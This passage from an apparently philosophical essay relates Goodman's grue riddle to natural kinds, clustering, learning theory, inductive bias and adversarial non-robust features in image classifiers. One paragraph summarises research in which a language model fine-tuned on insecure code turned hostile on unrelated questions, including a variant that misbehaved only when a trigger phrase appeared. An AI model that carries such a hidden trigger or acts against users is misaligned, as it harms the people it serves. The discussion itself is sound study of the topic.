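Some realists argue that the success of scientific categories is evidence that they are real kinds. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, sets out the argument that it would be a fluke if these categories were so effective and yet did not correspond to real divisions in the world. The argument does not extend easily to the features that networks use, because Khalidi has in mind categories that help people explain and control things as well as predict them. So far, *f* has only predicted one label in one collection, and the position of the stars and moons did that perfectly in the toy images.

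### Categories that would serve many inquirers

In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) raises a different objection to the idea that kinds are wholly independent of us. Scientists' categories depend partly on what they want to explain. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals into species. If chemists had cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge, they might have classified substances by density. It would then be remarkably lucky if our particular interests had led us to the kinds that nature contains.

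A realist might reply that scientists with the wrong interests would make poor predictions and so discover their mistake. Franklin-Hall answers that a scientist who cared only about very coarse patterns would adopt coarse categories and predict those patterns well. She would succeed by her own standards, so nothing would prompt her to change them.

Franklin-Hall proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve both actual inquirers and most "neighbouring agents", whose aims and cognitive abilities differ from ours to some extent. Suiting our own aims is not enough, so a group of three ceiling fans and a geranium would not be a natural kind even if picking it out were our only aim. She calls natural kinds bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them. They exist partly because properties come in clusters, so that inquirers who care about different properties often arrive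 at the same grouping, and partly because some things have many uses in explanation. For example, anyone who wants to understand a snail's ganglia or a seal's cerebellum will need the category of neurons.

On this account, we need to know what causes the texture and who else would benefit from sorting things by it. If the texture reflects the structure of fur, the grouping might be useful to people who study heat loss or parasites, and to agents with senses unlike ours. If it reflects the phone's software, the grouping would interest investigators who trace the origin of photographs, but probably not many others. People don't have to be able to perceive the texture, because the test includes agents with other abilities. A neural network might be one of these agents, and researchers can investigate whether separately trained networks learn the same features.

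The account still depends on us in several ways. The neighbouring agents are *our* neighbours, and Franklin-Hall allows that we determine how to measure distance between agents and how far the neighbourhood extends. A network whose only aim is to match labels might count as a neighbour or be too remote, and no further fact would settle which. She also holds that her principle is correct because it fits best with our considered commitments. Someone who wanted to steer future scientists towards particular questions, rather than leave them categories useful for many purposes, might reasonably adopt another principle.

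She responds that the resulting kinds are objective enough, because a modest change in our interests would rarely change which categories are useful to a wide range of inquirers. Khalidi would go further. He argues that an interest in finding the world's real groupings can lead people to them, so categories that depend on interests need not be mere conventions. For *f*, the dependence seems fairly harmless, because our interests may affect whether we call the grouping a natural kind but not whether the fur or the phone causes the texture.

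A more serious limitation for Goodman's problem is that Franklin-Hall takes the features of things for granted. She assumes, for the sake of argument, that there is a privileged set of features that includes green but not grue, and asks only how to group the things that have them. She suspects that her objection to realism about kinds would undermine itself if extended to features, because it relies on claims about causes, which may presuppose facts about features. That may be a good reason to accept that some features are privileged, but it does not establish whether *f* is one of them.

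### Whether clustering algorithms discover kinds

If kinds are clusters, a program that finds clusters might discover kinds from data without labels, which is called *unsupervised* learning. Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, reports a dispute about this between David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg. Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". One of his examples was *k*-means, which divides data into *k* groups, where the user chooses *k*. It looks for *k* central points such that the data lie as close as possible to the nearest one.

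Sterkenburg replied that the user has already made the decisive choice, because the algorithm needs a rule for measuring how far apart two items are. Suppose we photograph a dog and a cat with each of two phones, and record two numbers for each picture. Ear shape is 1 for the dog and 2 for the cat, and texture is 1 for the first phone and 2 for the second. If we multiply the ear numbers by ten before measuring distances, *k*-means with *k* = 2 groups the pictures by animal. If we multiply the texture numbers by ten instead, it groups them by phone. The grouping thus depends on the choice of distance, just as induction in Goodman's riddle depends on the choice of predicates.

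Sterkenburg also argued that clustering has no clear standard of success, and cited a mathematical proof that no ideal clustering algorithm is possible. Watson answered that choices such as the distance rule belong to the algorithm. Supervised learning requires similar choices, and without them little would remain of the notion of an algorithm. He proposed that good clusters should be stable, meaning that they reappear in different samples of the data, and that they should generalise to new data.

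Mollema thinks both go too far. He argues against Sterkenburg that an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate natural kinds, and that whether it has done so is an empirical question. He objects that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" could cover almost any mental process. He also doubts that everyday thought divides the world into natural kinds. People use "water" for many liquids that contain much besides H₂O, and they did not arrive at H₂O by clustering what they saw.

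Watson's criteria are sensible but would not settle the phone example. With thousands of pictures instead of four, grouping by animal and grouping by phone could both be stable and extend to new pictures of the same sort. Watson would accept this, since he thinks different clusterings can be right answers to different questions. But we don't learn from the algorithm which question we have asked. Someone who wants to know about dogs has to choose a distance that gives weight to differences between animals, and must already know something about what those differences are.

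### Accurate labels without a kind

In *supervised* learning, a network learns from labelled examples. If it can then label new cases accurately, one might infer that the label corresponds to a real kind. Neuroscientists have argued over this inference in the case of "male" and "female" brains. A University of Melbourne article reports that algorithms can predict a person's sex from a brain scan with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, and that some researchers take this to show that there are two types of brain.

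Daphna Joel and colleagues set a stricter standard, which Mind Hacks' *no male and female brain types* (2017) summarises. They require that particular brain features differ between the sexes with little overlap, and that each brain have only "male" or only "female" features. On Joel's view, the categories would be justified only if knowing that someone had a "female" brain let us predict other things about it.

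A classifier can be accurate even when these conditions fail, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a brain has 25 features, each with two forms, one found in 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men and the other in the rest. Suppose also that the features vary independently within each sex. No single feature is a good guide to sex, but a program that counts the forms and goes with the majority will be right about 85 percent of the time. Even so, the average brain has ten features in the form more common in the other sex. Someone who learns the person's sex can predict any given feature with only 60 percent accuracy, and learning other features will not improve this, so the features hardly form a cluster.

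Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, argues against treating male and female brains as natural kinds, and warns more generally against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification. She thinks both sides of the dispute have made implausible assumptions about what a kind requires, so she bases her conclusion on theories that treat kinds as clusters of properties rather than on Joel's demand for complete consistency. A supervised program looks for any combination of features that separates the labels, whether or not those features have anything else in common. Ward allows that some unsupervised methods might help identify kinds if researchers use them cautiously.

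The argument also applies to *f*. When a network uses *f* to label dogs accurately, we can conclude that *f* is correlated with the label, which we already knew, but not that pictures with the texture have anything else in common. Dogs may still be a natural kind, but our reasons for thinking so come from their anatomy and descent, not from the network's accuracy.

Accuracy can also depend on where the data came from. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025) object in *Not so binary or generalizable* that one widely publicised brain classifier lost much of its accuracy on people outside the original sample, misclassifying 18 percent of them. A classifier that relied on the phone's texture would fail in a similar way.

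## The view that learnability and simplicity decide

The mathematical theory of learning puts a condition on the whole set of hypotheses that a learner considers, whereas philosophers who appeal to past use, human perception or natural kinds look for something special about the good predicates themselves. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni brought this idea from learning theory to philosophers in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), which they summarise in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009). They think we should ask how likely an inductive method is to give correct conclusions. Unlike Goodman, they doubt that we can justify inductive methods by adjusting our rules and judgments until the two agree, because the results tend to be fragile.

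Their basic learner starts with a set of rules for labelling cases and picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the set contains every possible rule, this method permits any inference about new cases, as the earlier pair of classifiers with the same training record illustrates. If the set is limited enough, a rule that fits plenty of data will probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the set. The rules don't have to be natural to meet this condition, since a set of rules about grue and bleen can be just as limited as one about green and blue.

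### How many emeralds are enough

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents a simple version of the guarantee. Suppose a learner considers a finite set $H$ of hypotheses, one of which is true. The learner sees $m$ examples, which come independently from some probability distribution, and picks any hypothesis that agrees with all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this hypothesis will be wrong about no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of further cases from the same distribution, provided that

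$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses. To prove the formula, call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad hypothesis agrees with a single random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $m$ examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all $m$ examples is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The formula gives a value of $m$ that keeps this below $\delta$.

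To apply this to emeralds, let each example be the date on which someone examines an emerald and the emerald's colour. Let $H$ contain "all emeralds are green" and 1,000 grue hypotheses, each with a different date for the switch from green to blue. We want to be at least 95 percent sure of ending up with a hypothesis that is wrong about at most 1 percent of emeralds, so $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The formula gives 100 × (ln 1,001 + ln 20), or about 990.4, so 991 emeralds are enough. Any particular bad hypothesis has less than one chance in 21,000 of agreeing with all of them.

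The number of hypotheses has little effect on how many examples are needed, because only its logarithm enters the formula. With a million grue hypotheses instead of a thousand, 1,682 emeralds would be enough. But the number of hypotheses must still be limited. If there are $N$ possible cases and the learner considers every way of labelling them with two labels, there are $2^N$ hypotheses, and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 the formula requires at least 69 times as many examples as there are cases.

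Many useful sets of hypotheses are infinite, and for these the theory replaces the count with the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of cases that hypotheses in the set can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind, and a lower one gives a stronger guarantee. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues from this that if we want reliable predictions, and if VC dimension is a fair measure of simplicity, we should start from as simple a set of hypotheses as we can.

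Simplicity in this sense does not count against grue. The set of hypotheses on which emeralds are green up to some date and blue afterwards, with one hypothesis for each possible date, has a VC dimension of 1, which is very low. The set can match either colour for one emerald, but for two emeralds from different dates, no hypothesis in it makes the earlier one blue and the later one green. A set with only one hypothesis has a VC dimension of 0, whether that hypothesis is "all emeralds are green" or "all emeralds are grue".

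### Emeralds from after the switch

Now suppose that all 1,000 switch dates in the example fall in 2040 or later, and that all 991 emeralds were examined before 2040. Every hypothesis in $H$ agrees with every emerald, so the learner may pick any of them. This is consistent with the theorem, because the examples come from a distribution of emeralds examined before 2040, and all 1,001 hypotheses are accurate about every one of those. The guarantee does not cover emeralds examined later, and the hypotheses disagree only about those.

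A random sample from all the emeralds that anyone will ever examine would avoid the problem. It would probably include some stones examined after 2040, and these would rule out the grue hypotheses that are wrong about many emeralds. But nobody can take such a sample before 2040.

Aaronson thinks the theorem's most serious drawback is its assumption that new cases come from the same distribution. In his view, the theorem is a good model of a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not of Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any yet observed. The statistician Glenn Shafer, commenting on Harman and Kulkarni in Abstracta, traces the worry to 1703. Jacob Bernoulli had proposed using past records to estimate how often a young person would outlive an old one. Gottfried Leibniz replied that new diseases could appear, and that no number of recorded deaths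 limits what may happen in future.

Shafer adds that the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods often fail statistical tests of the assumption, and that researchers commonly shuffle the data before applying the methods. Shuffling makes the held-out cases resemble the training cases, so the guarantee applies to them. But it also hides any change over time in the data, and it cannot add cases from after the period the data cover.

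The theorem also assumes that one of the hypotheses in $H$ is true. Harman and Kulkarni's version does not need this assumption, but it only guarantees a rule close to the best *in the set*, which may be much worse than the best possible rule. A learner who considers "all emeralds are grue" and leaves out "all emeralds are green" still has a limited set. If emeralds stay green, the learner will be wrong about every emerald first examined after the switch. Learning therefore requires limits on the hypotheses, and choosing the right limits is Goodman's problem again. Shafer makes a similar point about support vector machines, a type of classifier that Harman and Kulkarni discuss. Their success depends on a formula for comparing cases, and choosing the formula means choosing which features to use for prediction.

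### Counting the bits

Perhaps we should prefer hypotheses with short descriptions. In our language, "All emeralds are green" needs one colour word, while the grue hypothesis needs two and a date. For someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen", the green hypothesis is the longer one. For this reason, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue as a problem for Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express.

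The effect can be large. Suppose the grue hypothesis takes 20 more bits to state in our language than the green one. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight, so we start with odds of about a million to one in favour of green. If the green hypothesis takes 20 more bits in the grue speaker's language, she starts with the same odds in favour of grue. Before *t*, both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, so neither of us has reason to change these odds, however many emeralds we examine.

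Mathematicians have a partial answer. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same output differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the output, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-*n* effect", which matters less as learning problems grow. If a hypothesis takes a billion bits to state, a few hundred more for translating colour words are negligible. He makes an exception for languages that differ in expressive power. To someone who could not solve differential equations even approximately, Newton's mechanics might seem as complicated as the epicycles, because of a real gap in that person's mathematics rather than an arbitrary choice of words.

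But "all emeralds are green" is a short hypothesis, so the overhead of translating between vocabularies can determine whether it is simpler than its grue rival. Aaronson agrees that the choice of vocabulary could affect a prediction about emeralds, and he does not claim that complexity theory solves the riddle. He thinks the remaining question, why grue goes "against the grain of the world", is mainly about the world, not language.

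Enough data might make the choice of language irrelevant. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019), a paper on the foundations of physics, proves a theorem of this kind about *algorithmic probability*, the measure behind Solomonoff's method. If a computer program can check whether a regularity holds, and the regularity has held every time so far, the probability that it holds the next time approaches 1 as observations accumulate, whatever programming language defines the measure.

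This does not help before *t*. "Every emerald is grue" is also a regularity that a program can check, given the date, so the theorem applies to it as well as to "every emerald is green". The two results don't contradict each other, because the theorem describes the limit, and by then the switch date has passed and the emeralds satisfy at most one of the two regularities. The grue speaker will probably recover quickly, since no language can have short descriptions for more than a few switch dates. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than ten bits. But if emeralds stay green, she will have made the wrong prediction at *t*.

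Müller accepts that we come to trust the regularity faster in some languages than in others, and that nothing determines the correct probability after a given number of observations. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in this field generally prove only results that hold for every choice of language. Those results don't include a prediction about the first emerald after *t*.

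### Simplicity relative to what we can measure

Scorzato proposes to remove simplicity's dependence on language by combining simplicity with a condition on measurement. He shows that we can make any theory short, however absurd, by introducing a symbol, Ξ, that stands for all its equations and then stating the theory as "Ξ = 0". He therefore requires a theory to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, and he restricts what can go on the list. A single direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error that has no gaps. One reading of a thermometer may give 20 ± 1°C, but not "either 20 ± 1°C or 30 ± 1°C".

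Grue violates this condition. Suppose someone examines a green stone so close to *t* that the clock cannot show whether it was before or after. The measurement gives one small range of colours in terms of green and blue, but two separate ranges in terms of grue and bleen, since the stone is grue if it was examined before *t* and bleen if it was examined after. The same problem arises long after *t* for a green emerald in a drawer, if nobody recorded when it was first seen.

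One objection is that someone could build a detector that measures grue directly. Scorzato replies that we can choose which words to treat as basic, but we have much less freedom over what we can measure. A detector that internally combined a colour sensor with a clock would produce the same gap, unless it reported a wider margin and so became less accurate. A truly new kind of detector would need new laws of physics and at least one new measurable quantity, which would make the grue theory longer.

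He then defines a theory's *epistemic complexity* as the length of its assumptions in the shortest formulation that is logically equivalent to it and permits the same measurements with the same precision. If two theories fit the existing evidence equally well, we discard the clearly more complex one. Convexity, his name for the absence of gaps, is not enough on its own, because someone could use only well-behaved quantities and still state a crude law with a long list of exceptions.

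This is a real difference between green and grue, and a grue speaker with our instruments would find it too, so the proposal comes closer than most to meeting Neth's condition. But the argument depends on which instruments are possible, and we learned that by induction. A grue speaker could suppose that the laws governing colour sensors will change at *t*. Her supposition fits every measurement so far, and we can reject it as needlessly complex only if we already accept our own account of what the sensors measure. This would not trouble Scorzato, who says that we can only test assumptions about measurement together with the rest of a theory. He does not try to show that simple theories will go on succeeding. He wants to describe the standard that scientists use, which is closer to what Goodman asked for.

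The proposal gives mixed results for features. Small errors in the pixel values produce a small, unbroken range of values for the texture feature *f*, but they produce two ranges for its grue-like rival *f\** when the image is examined very close to *t*. The definition of *f\** also needs a date, so Scorzato's rule favours *f* without appeal to past use or to what people can see.

The rule does worse on the toy images of stars and moons, in which an object's position predicts its type as well as its shape does. Position is directly measurable and simpler to define than shape, so if these images were the only evidence, the rule would discard the shape hypothesis. Scorzato could reply that accuracy concerns all existing evidence, and that people have seen stars and moons elsewhere. That is a good defense of the rule for people, but not for a network that has only these images.

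In practice, nobody can search every formulation of a theory, so Scorzato lets scientists estimate its complexity from the way they usually state it. To that extent, entrenched vocabulary still influences the result.

### How a simple network extends a property

The sample bound applies to any hypothesis that fits the data, but it gives no method for finding one. Training a neural network does find one, but the network's design and the details of its training make some hypotheses easier to reach than others. Researchers call this tendency an *inductive bias*. It determines which of the hypotheses that fit the data the network is likely to learn, much as the choice of language determines which hypotheses are short.

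*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out this bias exactly for one simple type of network. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. It first converts the item into a list of numbers, called a *hidden representation*, and then converts that list into predictions. Both steps are linear, meaning that they involve only multiplying by weights and adding. Training starts from very small random weights.

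The network learns the strongest distinctions first. A distinction is strong if it accounts for much of the variation in the items' properties, as the one between animals and plants does. The time needed to learn a distinction of strength $s$ is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

Suppose someone then teaches the trained network that a pine has a new property, changing only the weights that lead to that property. If $h_{\text{pine}}$ and $h_{\text{rose}}$ are the hidden representations of the two plants, the network predicts the property for a rose with strength

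$$\frac{h_{\text{pine}}\cdot h_{\text{rose}}}{\lVert h_{\text{pine}}\rVert^{2}} .$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the same sum for the pine's list paired with itself, so the pine gets a value of 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early in training the network has learned only to separate plants from animals, and represents both pine and rose as (2, 0). It then extends the new property to the rose at full strength. Later it also separates trees from flowers, and represents the pine as (2, 1) and the rose as (2, −1). The strength for the rose falls to (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6, while an oak at (2, 1) still gets 1. Saxe and colleagues point out that children's generalisations narrow in a similar way as they grow up.

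They also calculate which categories such a network can learn at all. Suppose a category consists of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, in an environment of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. The network learns the category only if its *coherence*,

$$C=\text{SNR}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},$$

is greater than 1. SNR measures how much more common the shared properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. One of 30 items that share 30 properties has a coherence of about 0.71, and the network misses it.

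This seems to count against grue, since emeralds examined before *t* and sapphires examined later have little in common besides being grue. The result resembles Boyd's view that kinds are clusters of properties, except that the network finds the clusters without anyone specifying which properties matter. But the network works with the properties its designers chose to record. Suppose they had recorded "grue" wherever they recorded "green". All the training examples come from before *t*, so every number in the data would be the same, and the network would learn the same weights. For a new stone labelled an emerald, it would predict "grue" as strongly as it now predicts "green". If the designers had recorded both properties, it would predict both, even for a stone first examined after *t*. The similarities the network learns explain how it extends the recorded properties to new cases, but not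 why those were the right properties to record.

### Pulling apart cues that coincide

Deep networks for real images are too complicated for such exact analysis, so researchers study their biases by experiment. Shape and texture coincide in most photographs of cats, much as shape and position did in the toy images of stars and moons. An experimenter has to separate the two cues to find out which one a network uses.

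Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019. They used software to combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, for example a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the images by shape, while convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, mostly identified them by texture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many researchers concluded that networks of this type have a built-in bias towards texture.

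*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to the design of that experiment. The borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which gave them an advantage with a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. A forced choice may also reveal which cue is more conspicuous, but a network does not necessarily depend on that cue in normal images.

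They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly disturbs the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. They used a smoothing filter to reduce texture and converted the images to grey to remove colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the same images into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

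| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. However, by their own measures, a smoothing filter like the one they used left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the difference in accuracy could be due to this weaker treatment of texture.

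The comparison between the two versions of ResNet50 avoids this problem, because both were tested on the same altered images. They have the same architecture, but with local shape disrupted, one kept 28 percent of its accuracy and the other 62 percent. So the way a network is trained can change which cues it relies on. The cues also depend on the training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 separately on different sorts of images, it relied mostly on local shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images, and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

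The same question arises when developers train a language model further on a narrow set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against people's interests". After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked a selection of questions unrelated to code, and about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on security.

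In another version, the insecure code appeared only when a request contained a certain trigger phrase, and the trained model misbehaved only when a prompt contained that phrase. Like grue, this rule depends on a condition that changes what it predicts. The model could learn the condition because its training included examples with and without the phrase, whereas people observing emeralds before *t* have no examples from after *t*.

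### From explanation to justification

An inductive bias explains why a network extends one pattern and not another. Whether it also justifies the network's predictions depends on how well it suits the cases the network will be applied to. A preference for texture might work poorly for identifying cats but well for identifying farmland in aerial photographs. No property of the preference itself, such as being simple or built in, makes it right for both tasks.

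We can sometimes check a network's predictions without knowing anything about its bias. Suppose a trained classifier correctly labels all 300 new images drawn at random from the same source as its training images. We are testing only one hypothesis, so $|H|$ is 1, and the formula with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and $\delta$ at 0.05 requires 300 examples. If the classifier's true error rate were above 1 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of labeling them all correctly. This gives us good reason to trust its labels for further images from this source, even if we don't know which features it uses.

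In his comments on Harman and Kulkarni, the philosopher Michael Strevens complains that theories of this kind justify only methods, by showing that the methods will succeed in the long run. A traveller about to board an aircraft wants to know whether the current theory of aerodynamics can be trusted, and would take little comfort from knowing that scientists reached it by a method that will eventually work. A test on new cases partly answers this complaint, because it supports a particular classifier after a finite number of examples, although only for cases of the same kind.

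For other kinds of cases, appealing to the history of the bias has the same weakness as Quine's appeal to natural selection. Engineers keep the designs and training methods that score well and abandon the rest, so the biases of today's networks are probably not accidental. But past scores cannot distinguish between networks that differ only under untested conditions.

These standards treat visible and invisible features alike. If a classifier relies on *f* and passes the test, its guarantee is as good as that of a classifier that relies on ears and snouts. An attacker who makes the *f*-based classifier fail does not refute the guarantee, because images altered to fool a classifier do not come from the distribution in the test. For the same reason, the guarantee gives no reason to trust *f* on photographs from a new camera.

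## The view that non-robust features are real and projectible

Ilyas and colleagues tested experimentally whether ordinary image classifiers rely on features that people cannot perceive. If they do, the alteration that made GoogLeNet call a panda a gibbon may have added something that helps to identify gibbons in ordinary photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, contrast this with an older view, on which adversarial examples exploit faults in a network that are unrelated to the classes. If the older view were entirely correct, better training might remove the faults.

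### Learning from labels that look wrong

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network on 50,000 photographs with the correct labels.
2. For each of these photographs, they chose a target class and adjusted the pixels in 100 small steps until the network assigned the photograph to that class.
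3. They replaced the correct label with the target class.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels, then tested it on untouched photographs with the correct labels.

They limited the total change to each photograph. Spread evenly over the photograph's 3,072 pixel values, the largest allowed change is about 0.009 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered photographs look almost exactly like the originals, so the new labels seem wrong to a person.

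In one version, they picked a target class at random for each photograph. In the other, the target was the next class in a fixed list, so all the dogs were labelled "frog" and all the deer were labelled "dog". They also ran the experiment on part of ImageNet, with 203 of its categories grouped into nine broad classes. The table gives the second network's accuracy on untouched photographs, with ordinary training for comparison.

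| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 categories are breeds of dog. With the same number of test photographs from each category, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58 percent. The relabelled data did not encourage this, since the permutation moved the dogs to another class, but the CIFAR-10 results are clearer evidence.

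The result with random labels may have another explanation. An attack towards "cat" might make a photograph slightly more cat-like in ways a person could recognise if they were stronger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It scored 23.5 percent on the normal test after training on the randomly labelled photographs, so robust features could account for a good part of the result. After training on the permuted ones, it scored only 6.8 percent, worse than guessing.

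The permuted labels are a stricter test because the visible features now predict the wrong label. A network that learned from these data to recognise dogs by their snouts would label every dog a frog. The second network gave the correct label to 43.7 percent of the test photographs and the permuted label to 16.2 percent. Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a first network trained to resist attacks. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answers, so they should add little evidence for the target class. This time the second network learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. It gave the correct label to 5.8 percent of the photographs and the permuted label to 65.5 percent.

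### Rebuilding the photographs without the fragile features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training photographs should produce a less vulnerable network. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues worked indirectly. They began with *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has altered to do the most damage within a set limit. Such a network should learn to ignore features that the attacker can reverse.

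They then rebuilt every training photograph. To rebuild a picture of a frog, for example, they took another random training photograph and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer produced nearly the same numbers as it did for the frog. They labelled the result "frog". Any feature that the robust network ignored should have stayed roughly as it was in the random photograph, and so should no longer predict the label. They trained a new network on the rebuilt photographs in the ordinary way. As a control, they also rebuilt the photographs with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

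| Training | Accuracy on untouched photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the originals | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial, on the originals | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary, on photographs rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, on photographs rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The attacks here used half the total change allowed in the main experiment. The new network resisted about half of them, although its training included no protection against attack. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method. Still, the new network was much less robust than the one used to rebuild its photographs.

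Buckner mentions the lower accuracy on untouched photographs among the findings that suggest non-robust features are useful, but this is weak evidence by itself. Accuracy fell by 9.9 points with the robust network's photographs, but it also fell by 7.6 points in the control, which was meant to preserve the non-robust features, so most of the loss may come from rebuilding the photographs. The permuted labels are better evidence, because there the second network had to rely on the non-robust features to do well.

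### Whether the first network leaked its knowledge

The journal *Distill* published a set of responses to these experiments in August 2019. The critics largely reproduced the results, but researchers still dispute what the results mean. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the second network might be receiving information from the first. The first network had learned from correct labels, and Ilyas and colleagues used it to alter every photograph. Training on the altered photographs might therefore be an indirect form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

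Wallace showed that such a transfer can happen without altering the images. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it labelled 63.1 percent of the test photographs correctly. He then trained a new network only on the 18,768 training photographs that the first had mislabelled, using its wrong labels. The new network labelled 49.7 percent of the normal test photographs correctly. He also used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing, with these labels, recognised 91 percent of handwritten digits.

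Engstrom and colleagues reply that their own hypothesis predicts a transfer of features. The second network cannot just be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. And if the first network's features were useless on untouched photographs, a second network that acquired them would fail the test. They explain Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a field as a frog. A network that learns from this mistake will pick up the same association, which is often correct.

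Nakkiran's experiment in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) supports this reply. He altered photographs so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. When he trained a new network on them with permuted labels, it gave the correct label to 2.8 percent of the test photographs and the permuted label to 70.8 percent. When he instead used a standard attack of the same size to alter the photographs, the network trained on them gave the correct label to 33.2 percent. In both cases the training labels matched the first network's outputs, so that match alone does not transfer useful knowledge. The standard attack must have added something that helps to classify unaltered photographs.

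Nakkiran's photographs also show that some adversarial examples are faults of a single network, which Engstrom and colleagues accept. Networks do not always favour non-robust features when these conflict with robust ones. When Nakkiran used a standard attack that limited the change to each pixel value instead of the total change, the new network gave the permuted label 40.4 percent of the time and the correct label 23.7 percent of the time.

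The reply to Wallace seems right about usefulness, but the texture from the dog owners' phones would pass the same tests. The first network would learn to use it, and the attack would add traces of it to photographs of cats. A second network would learn to associate the texture with the label "dog" and would do well on untouched photographs from the same collection. The experiments show that non-robust features are projectible to new photographs from the same source, but they don't show whether the features come from the animals or the phone. Ilyas and colleagues did test their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers gathered later to check results on CIFAR-10. The network trained on random labels scored 55 percent and the one trained on permuted labels 44 percent, so the features were not peculiar to the original test set.

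Researchers also disagree about why networks have these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features are of little use to some other training methods.

### A lawful feature that an attacker can reverse

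A simple calculation shows that a feature can be a real property even if tiny changes can reverse it. Suppose each image consists of 10,000 numbers and has a label *y*, which is either +1 or −1. Each number equals 0.03*y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn independently for each number.

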